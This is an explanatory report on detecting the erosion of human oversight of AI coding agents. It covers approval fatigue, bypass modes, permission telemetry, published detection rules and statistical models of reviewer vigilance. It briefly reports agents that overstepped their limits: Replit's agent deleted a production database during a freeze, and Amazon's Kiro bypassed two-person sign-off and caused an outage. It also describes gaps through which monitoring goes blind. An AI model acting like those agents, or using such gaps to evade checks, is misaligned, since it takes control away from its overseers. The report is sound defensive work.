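# Treating the erosion of human oversight of AI agents as a detectable security event

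## Human oversight of AI agents, and what counts as a security event

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or call other programs. The model plans a step, takes it, observes the result and repeats. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and passes the results back. The harness can also hold approval checkpoints, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government.

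Human oversight is the arrangements through which people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule an AI agent. Erosion of oversight is a decline in people's actual ability or readiness to notice and stop harmful agent actions, and it can happen while every formal safeguard stays in place. One proposal, borrowed from computer security, is for an organisation to look for this decline in its logs, as it would look for an intruder, and to make someone responsible for dealing with it.

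### From a proposed command to a log entry

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, shows oversight at its smallest scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a developer asked the agent to clean up old branches, the abandoned lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the team's shared server, built a pattern that matched many of them, and issued a command to delete all the matches. The request was vague, the deletion was hard to reverse, and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

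In Manual mode, the harness stops before the command runs and shows the developer a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one proposed action. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and ask not to be prompted again for similar commands, or refuse it. According to Anthropic's documentation, this mode requires a person's answer before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

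The software then records the answer. Anthropic's monitoring guide describes an entry named "tool_decision", which records the tool, the outcome (accept or reject) and the source of the decision. A single yes and a standing yes produce different source values. The standing yes also saves an allow-rule, a setting that approves a class of actions in advance. When a later command matches the rule, no prompt appears, and the entry lists the configuration as the source. Another entry records each change of permission mode. These entries are telemetry, records that a system sends out about its own activity. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that an organisation has to switch telemetry on. By default, it also hides the arguments of each command. A security team that switched it on but kept the other defaults would learn that the developer had accepted a shell command, but not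 that the command deleted branches.

In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions now start in auto mode rather than manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. Auto mode uses automated approval, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the harness returns to prompting the person manually once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

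### Other ways to oversee an agent

A person can approve an agent's plan instead of judging its actions one at a time. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes out what it would change, and the harness normally blocks edits to the source code until the person accepts. The person can see the whole task when deciding, and one decision covers many actions. But the agent may not do what it planned. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Claude Code's approval screen also has an option that accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode, so a single keystroke can both approve the plan and determine how closely anyone watches the agent carry it out.

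A person can also watch the agent as it runs and interrupt or redirect it when something looks wrong. This takes little effort per action, but it works only if the person notices the problem in time.

The person can instead review the work afterwards. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files freely while the developer inspects the changes later. This mode also allows common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder. Later review suits work that people can undo, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent a message.

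*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents such methods as complementary tools that operators choose according to the length and stakes of the task. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterwards. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 documented incidents, including this one, into twelve kinds of failure. They concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the model. All twelve kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy, so keeping a person involved at every step did not rule out any of them.

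### Oversight that exists and oversight that works

Mitchell and colleagues write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight." Similarly, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that having a takeover button does not prove that a person has effective control. They treat human approval as a control channel that can itself fail, for example when prompts come too often, use terms the person does not understand, or arrive after the decision that mattered.

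The approval rate is the share of all permission prompts that reviewers approve. Anthropic puts it at 97% among Claude Code users. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. If a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts, five of them harmful, and refuses 30, the approval rate is 97% whether the refusals include all five harmful actions or none of them. The catch rate is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. An organisation can calculate the approval rate from its logs. To calculate the catch rate, it must also know which actions were harmful. The direct way to know is a planted test, also called a canary, in which someone inserts a known bad action and checks whether the reviewer stops it.

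Long before AI agents existed, psychologists and engineers had reasons to expect a gap between the two. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong and to overlook evidence against it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a deeper problem in industrial plants. As control systems become more advanced, the human contribution may become more crucial, but the work prepares operators less well to make it. Designers automate what they can, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency, when the plant needs an expert, may have become a beginner again. Bainbridge also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

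Bainbridge observed that a classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them log readings by hand, but that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a permission prompt requires an answer, but a person can give one without taking in the command.

Bainbridge also worried that automation relied on the skills of operators who had once run their plants by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Mitchell and colleagues extend this concern to AI agents, whose users may never learn the task they are supposed to check, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper gathers evidence from many kinds of automation but does not measure how quickly people get worse at reviewing agents.

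### Three forms of erosion

**Approval fatigue** is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as permission prompts accumulate. The developer from the earlier example reads the first few commands of the day carefully. By the sixtieth, they press yes at once, and that command deletes the team's branches. The checkpoint was on and the prompt appeared, so the log shows an ordinary acceptance. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests reduce scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and warn that this can happen long before a failure gets through.

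**Bypassed checkpoints** are controls that officially still apply but that a person or an agent gets around. A person can do this by starting Claude Code in bypass mode, which lets the agent act without permission prompts or any replacement check. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with prompts was pushing its engineers to skip the checks altogether. An agent can also bypass a control, as Amazon's Kiro did when it was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. Wang and colleagues report that the agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

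**Autonomy growth that nobody decided on** is harder to see, because each step is legitimate. A developer who is tired of approving test runs saves an allow-rule for every command that begins with "python". Python can run almost anything, so Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to approving any shell command. Months later the rule is still there, although the developer only chose to stop seeing prompts about tests and nobody decided that the agent should run arbitrary code. Zhu and Cai single out authority that outlasts the interaction in which someone granted it, and they ask for renewal conditions, a means of revocation and audit records.

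A vendor's update can have a similar effect. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it notified users and left existing administrator settings unchanged, but if a team had never chosen a setting, a classifier began making decisions that its members used to make. The change may well have made that team safer, since the classifier outperformed human reviewers in Anthropic's own tests. But it also left people with fewer decisions, and perhaps nobody on the team considered whether they wanted that.

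### How security teams detect and respond

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. An incident, under a definition the guide takes from US law, is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies or rules of acceptable use.

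A stolen password shows how a security team detects and handles an incident. Every login leaves a record, which the organisation's systems send to a central store. A detection rule, a query that raises an alert when a defined pattern appears, runs over these records. The pattern may be a departure from a baseline, the normal level of some measure. For example, an accountant who usually logs in from one city on weekdays might log in from another continent at three in the morning. An analyst reviews the alert, checks whether the facts meet the organisation's criteria for an incident and, if they do, declares one. An incident lead takes charge, and the team cancels the password, works out how the thief got it, repairs the damage and changes whatever allowed the theft. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by risk instead of handling them in order of arrival, because staff are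 limited.

Detection rules can produce false positives, which are alerts about harmless events, and false negatives, which are harmful events that raise no alert. Reducing one usually increases the other. Anthropic's tests of an earlier version of its auto-mode classifier show this tradeoff. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because only 52 real cases of overstepping were available. The NIST guide tells organisations to tune their monitoring until both kinds of error are acceptable, but doesn't set a correct balance between them.

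Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor their own protection mechanisms for signs of tampering, failure or compromise. They have hardware and software in mind, but the recommendation also applies to human oversight, because a reviewer at a permission prompt is a protection mechanism that can fail.

The definition of an incident fits some of the three forms of erosion better than others. An engineer who starts an agent in bypass mode against company policy has caused an incident, because violating policy is enough. A tired reviewer's hasty approvals are only events, unless they exceed a limit the organisation has already made policy, such as a maximum number of approvals per hour. Saved allow-rules are each permitted, and only a comparison with an agreed baseline shows that together they have eroded oversight.

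### The proposal

Under the proposal, an organisation records changes in how people oversee its agents, sets thresholds in advance for how much change it will tolerate, and names an owner who receives alerts and has the authority to act on them. The owner responds when a threshold is crossed, without waiting for a harmful action to get through.

Reid and colleagues come closest to this in print. They recommend a maximum review load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. To see whether reviewers are coping, the organisation tracks how long requests wait, how many approvals a reviewer gives per hour, how long each review takes, how often reviewers escalate or overrule, and how many planted errors they find. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. They also want reviewers to have the power to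 stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back its actions. Their controls for overloaded reviewers address fatigue much more than bypass or unplanned autonomy, and they leave each organisation to set the numbers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some of the same signals. Falling review times with steady approval rates may mean that reviewers are paying less attention, and a reviewer who misses a canary can be given a break, a different task or retraining. They add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job.

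To take an example with invented numbers, a company might limit each reviewer to forty high-risk prompts an hour and plant two inert bad commands a week. When a reviewer exceeds that limit and approves a planted command, the security engineer on duty gets an alert, pauses the less urgent agents and hands the queue to a colleague. Nothing harmful has run. A week later, another reviewer's average decision time drops from nine seconds to two, with no planted command in the queue. Whether the engineer should step in depends on whether quick approvals are linked to missed harmful commands, or whether this reviewer has simply learned to recognise safe ones.

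## What agent logs and detection rules can record

A security engineer can see that a reviewer's average decision time has dropped from nine seconds to two only if there is a record of how long each permission prompt waited for an answer. Claude Code can produce this record, but only through a beta feature that is off by default. The detection rules that the security companies Elastic and Splunk have published look for a single event, the start of an agent in bypass mode, and do not use records of decisions.

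### The decision record in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, the "tool_decision" entry records the time and identifiers for the user, session and call, as well as the tool, the answer and its source. The entry for the tool's result has the same call identifier, so an analyst can match an approval to what followed. A refused call has no result entry, so an analyst can see what a reviewer refused only if the organisation had already switched on logging of tool details.

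The source field has six possible values. In an interactive session they have these meanings:

| Source value | What settled the call |
|---|---|
| `config` | Settings, an allow-rule or deny-rule, the permission mode, an earlier grant in the same session, or the tool's status as inherently safe |
| `hook` | A script attached to the agent to check its actions |
| `user_permanent` | A person who approved the call and saved an allow-rule for similar ones |
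| `user_temporary` | A person who approved one call, or who granted file access for the rest of the session |
| `user_reject` | A person who chose "No" |
| `user_abort` | A person who dismissed the prompt without answering |

The value `config` in the source field is hard to interpret because it covers so many mechanisms. Claude Code records it when the agent reads a harmless file, when an old allow-rule lets a script run, and when bypass mode lets everything through. Anthropic notes that the entry does not indicate which mechanism applied. Automated approval seems to fall under `config` too, because the active permission mode is one of the mechanisms it covers. If a developer switches from auto mode to bypass mode, a classifier stops checking the agent's actions, but the source field stays the same.

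Anthropic's release notes for March 2026 list a bug that this field would have hidden. A company can set a central rule that certain actions always require a prompt, but until version 2.1.74, a developer's own allow-rule could override it, so the required prompts did not appear. The log would presumably have contained `config`, just as it would for an action the company had chosen to allow.

Developers can also run Claude Code non-interactively, from a script or inside another program, which changes what the same values mean. Suppose a person approves a command once and saves an allow-rule, and the agent then runs fifty matching commands. An interactive session records one `user_permanent` decision and fifty `config` decisions, so the person appears to have made 2% of them, whereas a non-interactive session records `user_permanent` all 51 times, as if the person had made every decision. An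 optional field shows how each session was launched, and anyone counting human decisions needs it to separate interactive sessions from non-interactive ones.

Non-interactive sessions have also had a more basic logging gap. In version 2.1.42, a user ran the same request in an interactive and a non-interactive session and found decision entries only in the interactive one. The non-interactive session still logged tool results, which include the source of each approval. But refused calls have no results, so any refusals would have been missing from the log.

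That gap now appears closed. Anthropic's current guide specifies which source values non-interactive sessions write in their decision entries. *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide for its desktop agent Cowork, also lists the decision entry, even though Cowork labels its sessions non-interactive. Anthropic's release notes from late February to early April 2026 do not mention a fix, so it is unclear when complete records begin. An organisation can test its own version by making a non-interactive session refuse one call and looking for the entry.

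Even complete records are not always comparable over time. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a permission request that failed for technical reasons as `user_reject`. It now logs such a failure as `config`. A team that upgraded could see a drop in recorded human refusals and mistake it for approval fatigue, even though its reviewers' behavior had not changed.

### Which measures of erosion the fields allow

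Analysts can easily calculate the approval rate for interactive sessions if they leave out decisions marked `config` or `hook`. The user and time fields also give approvals per reviewer per hour, one of the measures that Reid and colleagues recommend for spotting overload.

Both calculations depend on knowing who answered. When a company connects Claude Code through a direct API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the log entries identify an installation but not a named account, so the company has to add user names itself. When people call Claude from a shared Slack channel, the agent works under one identity for the whole organisation, so the standard user fields do not show who asked.

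Measuring decision time requires tracing, the beta feature mentioned above. According to Anthropic, tracing produces a separate record named "blocked_on_user", with the time spent waiting for the permission decision, the answer and its source. Short waits are more informative than long ones, because a reviewer who approves a forty-word command in half a second cannot have read it, while one who takes five minutes may have studied it or been doing something else. An average mixes the two, so a count of approvals that were too fast to involve reading would be a better warning sign.

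The documented log fields don't record whether the reviewer scrolled to the end of a command, opened the affected file or understood what the command would do. They also don't mark actions as harmful, so measuring the catch rate still requires planted tests. The logs can help to score these tests, because a security team can use a planted call's identifier to look up the reviewer's answer.

The most useful log entry for detecting bypassed checkpoints is "permission_mode_changed", which records the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic lists "permission mode escalation" among the signals for which a customer might write a detection rule, so it already treats one form of eroded oversight as a matter for security monitoring. Anthropic leaves baselines and alerts to the customer. If a session starts in bypass mode, the entry does not record that,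 because the mode has not changed. Neither this entry nor the decision entry has a documented field for the starting mode.

At the start of each session, Claude Code logs the hooks that are in place, and it records in a separate entry which central settings the session loaded. If a company's checking script disappears from the list of hooks on one laptop, that laptop has lost a safeguard even if its permission mode hasn't changed.

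Detection rules work only if log entries reach the company's log collector. A developer can switch off log export unless the company has locked that setting, and so can the settings file in a downloaded code repository. In Cowork, the network silently drops the entries if an administrator has not added the collector to the list of permitted addresses. An absence of entries may therefore mean either that no agent ran or that its entries never reached the collector.

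A second source of data can show which it was. Niemi describes how Elastic's security team plans to match Claude Code's entries with records from the computers themselves, which show the processes a command started and the files it wrote. The same match would reveal agents that ran without sending any logs. Niemi also suggests using the decision entries to find people who automatically approve risky kinds of tools. The team was still building these uses, and the post reports no results from them.

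### What other agents record

Cline is a coding agent that runs in code editors and on the command line. Its *OpenTelemetry Events Reference* describes a simpler record, in which the entry for each tool use has a yes-or-no field for automatic approval. The reference includes a sample query that calculates the share of each tool's uses that Cline approved automatically. Tracking that share from month to month directly measures growth in the agent's autonomy. But the field doesn't show whether an approval came from a narrow permission or a blanket one, so an analyst also needs the entry that Cline writes when someone switches its "YOLO mode" on or off.

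Cline also logs when a person accepts or rejects a file edit and when someone intervenes while a terminal command is running. Interventions are useful to log because a developer who has stopped watching an agent will presumably stop interrupting it. Cline replaces the text of each command with a hash, a code computed from the text that does not reveal it. This protects developers' privacy and still lets an analyst count repeats of the same command, but nobody can tell from the log whether a reviewer approved a test run or a deletion. Claude Code lets the organisation choose whether to log the command text.

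In OpenAI's Codex, an approval policy determines when the agent asks a person for approval, and a sandbox mode limits what its commands can reach. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists both settings among the fields that the security company's customers can use in their own rules. Falco is an open-source tool that raises alerts about suspicious activity on a computer. The approval policy field contains the value in force after Codex has combined the command line, the user's profile and the configuration file. For Claude Code, the same field contains the session's permission mode, which is missing from Claude Code's own log entries when a session starts in bypass mode.

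Sysdig's fields describe sessions, tool calls and changes to settings, but not a person's answer to an approval prompt or how long they took to answer. A rule built on these fields could detect that Codex had stopped asking for approval, but it could not detect that a reviewer was approving requests without reading them.

### Two published rules for bypass mode

When a developer types `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`, the operating system records the new process and its command line. Two published rules search for such records: Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* and Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated*. Neither rule needs the agent's own telemetry, so both still work when a developer has switched that telemetry off.

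| | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Process starts that Elastic's endpoint software records on Linux, macOS and Windows | Process titles from auditd, the Linux audit system |
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and opencode | Claude Code and Gemini |
| Logic | A known bypass option together with a known program name or location | The agent's name and a bypass option anywhere in the command line |
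| Schedule | Every five minutes | Every hour once someone enables it; off by default |
| Severity | Medium, with a risk score of 47 | Risk score of 20, which counts towards a machine's total risk without raising a finding of its own |
| Listed false positives | Approved sandboxes and automated builds, internal scripts, habitual use | Legitimate use by an administrator or network operator |
| Threat-catalogue tag | Disable or Modify Tools (T1562.001) | Execution Guardrails (T1480) |

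Elastic's rule is much broader than Splunk's. Elastic's query includes `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`, another way to start Claude Code in bypass mode, but Splunk's does not. Splunk's query for Gemini matches the short option `-y` only when a space follows it, so it would probably miss a command that ends with that option. Both rules rely on command-line options, so neither matches when someone selects bypass mode in a settings file instead.

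Elastic's broad rule groups together options that are not equally dangerous. For Codex, it matches both `--ask-for-approval never`, which removes the prompts, and `--sandbox danger-full-access`, which removes the limits on what commands can reach. An agent that never asks for approval but works inside a tight sandbox still has a safeguard. The rule also matches a Claude Code option named `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, which, going by its name, makes bypass mode available without necessarily turning it on. An analyst has to read the command line to find out which options triggered the alert.

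Elastic's investigation guide tells analysts to establish whether the agent ran on an isolated machine or a developer's ordinary workstation, and to check what it did after it started, looking for access to passwords or for data leaving the network. The guide also recommends removing the bypass option from scripts and replacing any credentials the agent could have reached. These steps address the risk that hidden instructions or malicious code could take over an agent that nobody checks.

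Neither rule measures how well people review an agent's commands, so a developer can approve sixty without reading any of them and trigger no alert. An engineer who sensibly runs an agent in a sealed test environment may trigger an alert every time.

Neither company publishes the rule's false-positive rate or miss rate. Splunk lists three tests as passing, two with a recorded dataset that users can replay. These tests show only that the query finds the example it was written to find, not how many bypassed sessions it would miss in a real company or how many of its alerts would deserve attention.

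### How threat catalogues classify the problem

Security teams label their rules with entries from shared catalogues to see which kinds of attack the rules cover. Both rules use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Elastic's label, Disable or Modify Tools, belongs to a group called Impair Defenses, which also covers switching off antivirus software. Under this label, the permission prompt counts as a defence and bypass mode as its removal, which matches the idea behind treating eroded oversight as a security event.

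Splunk's label fits less well. In ATT&CK, Execution Guardrails refers to malware that its author has restricted to run only on the intended target. Splunk's rule detects a user removing restrictions from an agent, which is nearly the opposite. A team that counted coverage by label would file the two rules under different threats, although both detect the same behaviour.

Neither rule has a label from the catalogues written for AI. One is MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Another is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The title of its entry ASI09, "human-agent trust exploitation", fits a reviewer who trusts an agent too readily better than either ATT&CK label does. But a reviewer can grow tired and careless without anyone exploiting them. An impatient developer who turns off the prompts is equally hard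 to place in a catalogue of attacks.

### Cutting down 250 alerts a day

Elastic warns that its rule raises one alert for every matching process start. If a company's developers and build systems started 1,000 agent sessions a day, a quarter of them in bypass mode, the rule would raise 250 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 42 hours a day, the work of more than five full-time analysts.

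Splunk's query would produce fewer results from the same sessions because it groups identical command lines on the same machine. Five identical starts within one hourly search become one result with a count of five. This grouping does not help an analyst decide which sessions matter. For that, the company has to add information that the process record lacks.

The type of machine is the easiest to add. Suppose 150 of the 250 sessions run on build servers or in sandboxes without internet access, which Elastic's rule lists as places to expect legitimate use. The company can exempt those machines, which leaves 100 alerts.

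Next, the company can check which credentials the agent can access. An agent that holds the password to a customer database can do far more damage than one on a laptop with no access to live systems. This check requires an up-to-date inventory of which users and machines hold which credentials. If 30 of the remaining 100 sessions have access to live systems, those become the urgent alerts, and the other 70 can go into a weekly summary for each team.

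The last condition is prior authorisation. The company keeps a register in which a manager approves bypass mode for a named person, machine and purpose, with an end date. If the register covers 20 of the 30 sessions, 10 alerts a day remain, which an analyst can review in under two hours.

These numbers are invented, but they show why an organisation has to decide what a rule should detect before it can measure the rule's error rate. Nearly all 250 alerts are correct if the rule is meant to find agents that started in bypass mode, but only 10 (4%) are correct if it is meant to find unauthorised loss of oversight where serious harm is possible.

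Each condition also creates a blind spot. An engineer tired of questions about bypass mode can move the work to an exempt build server. A sandbox can gain internet access months after being listed as exempt. If managers approve every request for bypass mode, the register becomes another prompt that people answer by habit. Exceptions should therefore expire, and someone should periodically check that the exempt machines are still isolated.

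### Rules for slower changes

Bypass mode leaves an obvious trace because someone has to choose it. Detecting gradual growth in an agent's autonomy requires different rules, and the available fields are enough to sketch two.

One detection rule would raise an alert when a developer saves a broad allow-rule. Claude Code's own decision entry is a poor basis for this alert because it has no documented field for the saved rule. With tool details switched on, the entry does contain the approved command, but a developer who approves `python test.py` may have allowed only that command or every Python program. Sysdig's list has a more suitable field, which contains the newly allowed permissions whenever Claude's settings file changes.

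The rule would compare each new permission with a short list of patterns that allow almost anything, including permission to run any shell command or to run a general-purpose language such as Python. Sysdig also has fields for the command that changed the settings file and how the change came about. These could help an analyst distinguish a developer's choice from a change made by a script or the agent. The alert would go to the person responsible for the team's oversight, who could narrow the permission or set an end date for it. For Codex, the nearest equivalent is a Sysdig field that lists projects the user has newly marked as trusted.

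A developer can grant a broad permission without meaning to. Claude Code sometimes suggested overly broad patterns when a user chose "always allow", until Anthropic fixed this in March 2026, according to its release notes. A developer who accepted such a suggestion may not have known how much it permitted. Many narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one, so the organisation should count each developer's saved permissions every month as well as checking new ones.

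The other rule would raise an alert when people decide a falling share of an agent's actions. The obvious calculation is the number of tool calls people decide divided by the total number of tool calls, but it can mislead. Suppose a team's agents make 1,000 tool calls in January. Of these, 500 are harmless file reads that need no approval, an allow-rule approves 200, and people decide the other 300, so the human share is 30%. By June, file reads have risen to 1,500 and the other numbers are the same. The human share has halved to 15%, although people still decide as many consequential actions as before.

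Leaving out the file reads solves this. People then decide 300 of 500 consequential calls in each month, or 60%. If allow-rules had taken over half of the people's decisions by June, the share would have fallen to 30% because people were actually deciding fewer calls. A team might set the rule to alert when the share stays more than a third below the previous two months' average for two weeks in a row.

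Updates to the agent can also move the baseline. In two releases in March 2026, Anthropic added 17 shell commands, most of them for reading or formatting information, to the list that Claude Code approves without asking. According to Anthropic's release notes for November 2026, a larger change stopped tool calls made by "mods", a type of add-on for Claude Code, from raising a permission prompt, even where the user's own rules require one. Rules that forbid an action and the organisation's policy still apply to these calls. Either change would reduce the share of decisions that people make. The exported records include the software version, so an analyst can check whether a fall in that share coincides with an update. If it does, the owner still has to decide whether the new level is acceptable, rather than simply reset the baseline.

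The share can also fall when control becomes stricter. Another setting introduced that month makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. People then make fewer decisions, but the agent can also do less. The rule should therefore use the decision field to count automatic approvals separately from automatic refusals.

The human share also doesn't measure how carefully people decide. If a team responds to an alert by deleting its allow-rules, the human share will recover because every routine command raises a prompt again. Reviewers will then have more prompts to answer each hour and may read each one less carefully.

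## Statistical models of a tiring reviewer

Counting the decisions people make does not show how good those decisions are. The approval rate, which is the figure most organisations have available, is nearly useless for judging vigilance.

### What the approval rate measures

Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, f the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses, and c the catch rate. Harmless prompts make up 1 − p of the total, and the reviewer approves 1 − f of them. Harmful prompts make up the remaining p, and the reviewer approves 1 − c of those. The approval rate A is the sum of the two:

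A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers refuse 3% of harmless ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful prompts then approves 96.91% of all prompts, and a reviewer who catches only 10% approves 96.99%. The gap is just 0.08 percentage points because the catch rate affects only the one prompt in 1,000 that is harmful.

An organisation would need roughly 725,000 prompts from each reviewer to detect a gap that small, and even then it could not tell what had caused it. A reviewer who began refusing 2.92% of harmless commands instead of 3% would produce the same gap without missing any more harmful ones.

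The approval rate does measure f quite precisely. If A is 97% and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, f must be between 2.9% and 3.0%, whatever the catch rate. But people refuse harmless requests for many reasons. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, and many of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work, so a low approval rate does not prove vigilance either.

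The difference between the same two reviewers is easy to see on a chart when harmful prompts are common, as they might be during an attack. If one prompt in ten is harmful, their approval rates are 88.3% and 96.3%.

Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence, describes a reviewer better. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. In this framework, each command gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and the reviewer refuses the command when that impression exceeds a personal threshold. Discriminability is how well the reviewer's impressions separate harmful commands from harmless ones. Response bias is where the reviewer sets the threshold.

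To separate the two, a test has to include both kinds of item. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a person who sees 25 faces and later says "yes" to all 25 when asked whether they have seen them before. That person may have a perfect memory, or no memory and a habit of saying yes. Likewise, a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%.

The usual measure of discriminability is d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that in the morning a reviewer refuses 90% of harmful commands (c) and 10% of harmless ones (f), which gives a d′ of 2.56. By the afternoon, c has dropped to 50%. If f has dropped to 0.5%, d′ is still about 2.56, so the reviewer tells the commands apart as well as before but has become more lenient. If f is still 10%, d′ has halved to 1.28, and the reviewer has become worse at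 telling them apart. A reminder of the harm a bad approval can do might help a reviewer who has become lenient, but one who has become worse at telling commands apart probably needs a break.

### Other signs of fading attention

Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that a reviewer's judgement may be declining. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
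|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, or stop getting longer for complicated work | The reviewer knows the commands better, or the interface has improved |
| Disagreement over time | The reviewer overrules the agent less and less | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Requests for evidence | The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | The prompt already contains what the reviewer needs |
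| Planted tests | The reviewer approves a known bad action | The test was unusually hard, or the miss was bad luck |
| The agent's style | Output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue | Tasks late in a session are simpler, or the vendor has updated the model |

The innocent explanation for shorter reviews has some experimental support. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A company that adopted such an interface would see review times fall with no loss of oversight.

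Still, the time a person spends on a task is somewhat informative about whether they noticed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the gap probably overstates how much longer they spent examining the code. These times are also for whole programming tasks, whereas a permission prompt may take only seconds.

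Most of the other signals in that study were weaker. When people failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably. People spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not, and they may have been reading or thinking. A detection rule that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would tend to flag the more careful reviewers.

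Counting requests for evidence can also overstate how actively people oversee an agent. In 65 of 71 attempts at a task with a hidden defect, people made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but they fixed only 28 of the defects. In 23 attempts the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Making an extra check mattered less than whether it addressed something that could go wrong in that task.

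When a reviewer disagrees with an agent less often over several months, the reviewer may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. Anthropic found that its own staff intervened less often over a period in which Claude Code succeeded more often at their hardest tasks. Comparisons within a single day are more useful, because the same version of an agent does not improve between morning and afternoon, while its reviewer may tire. An analyst still has to check that the afternoon's work was similar to the morning's.

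Mitchell and colleagues present the comparison of style and fatigue as a new idea and report no trial of it. Its weakness is that many things change over a long session. Agents may write more summaries near the end of a task, as people tire, without either causing the other. Dense output could also be what tires the reviewer. An organisation could investigate by giving the agent identical requests early and late in a session and comparing the answers. The concern behind the measure is that developers may train agents on approvals, which would reward whatever style tired people approve.

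### How many planted tests it takes

In the 1970s, programmers planted bugs in software to see what share of them testers would find, and airport security tests its screeners with planted images. The same method works for a reviewer of agents. If a reviewer refuses 30% of planted harmful commands and three real ones in a month, the best estimate is that about ten real ones arrived and seven got through.

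This estimate assumes that planted commands are as hard to spot as real ones, but difficulty varies widely. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed the hidden defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% of attempts at another. If a company used easy tests in spring and hard ones in autumn, it could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become much less vigilant.

Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses from the organisation's own history, which should make the tests more realistic. Someone with enough time and resources first works out the right answer for each case. The organisation then compares these answers with what reviewers decide under their normal workload, to see which kinds of failure reviewers miss at full speed.

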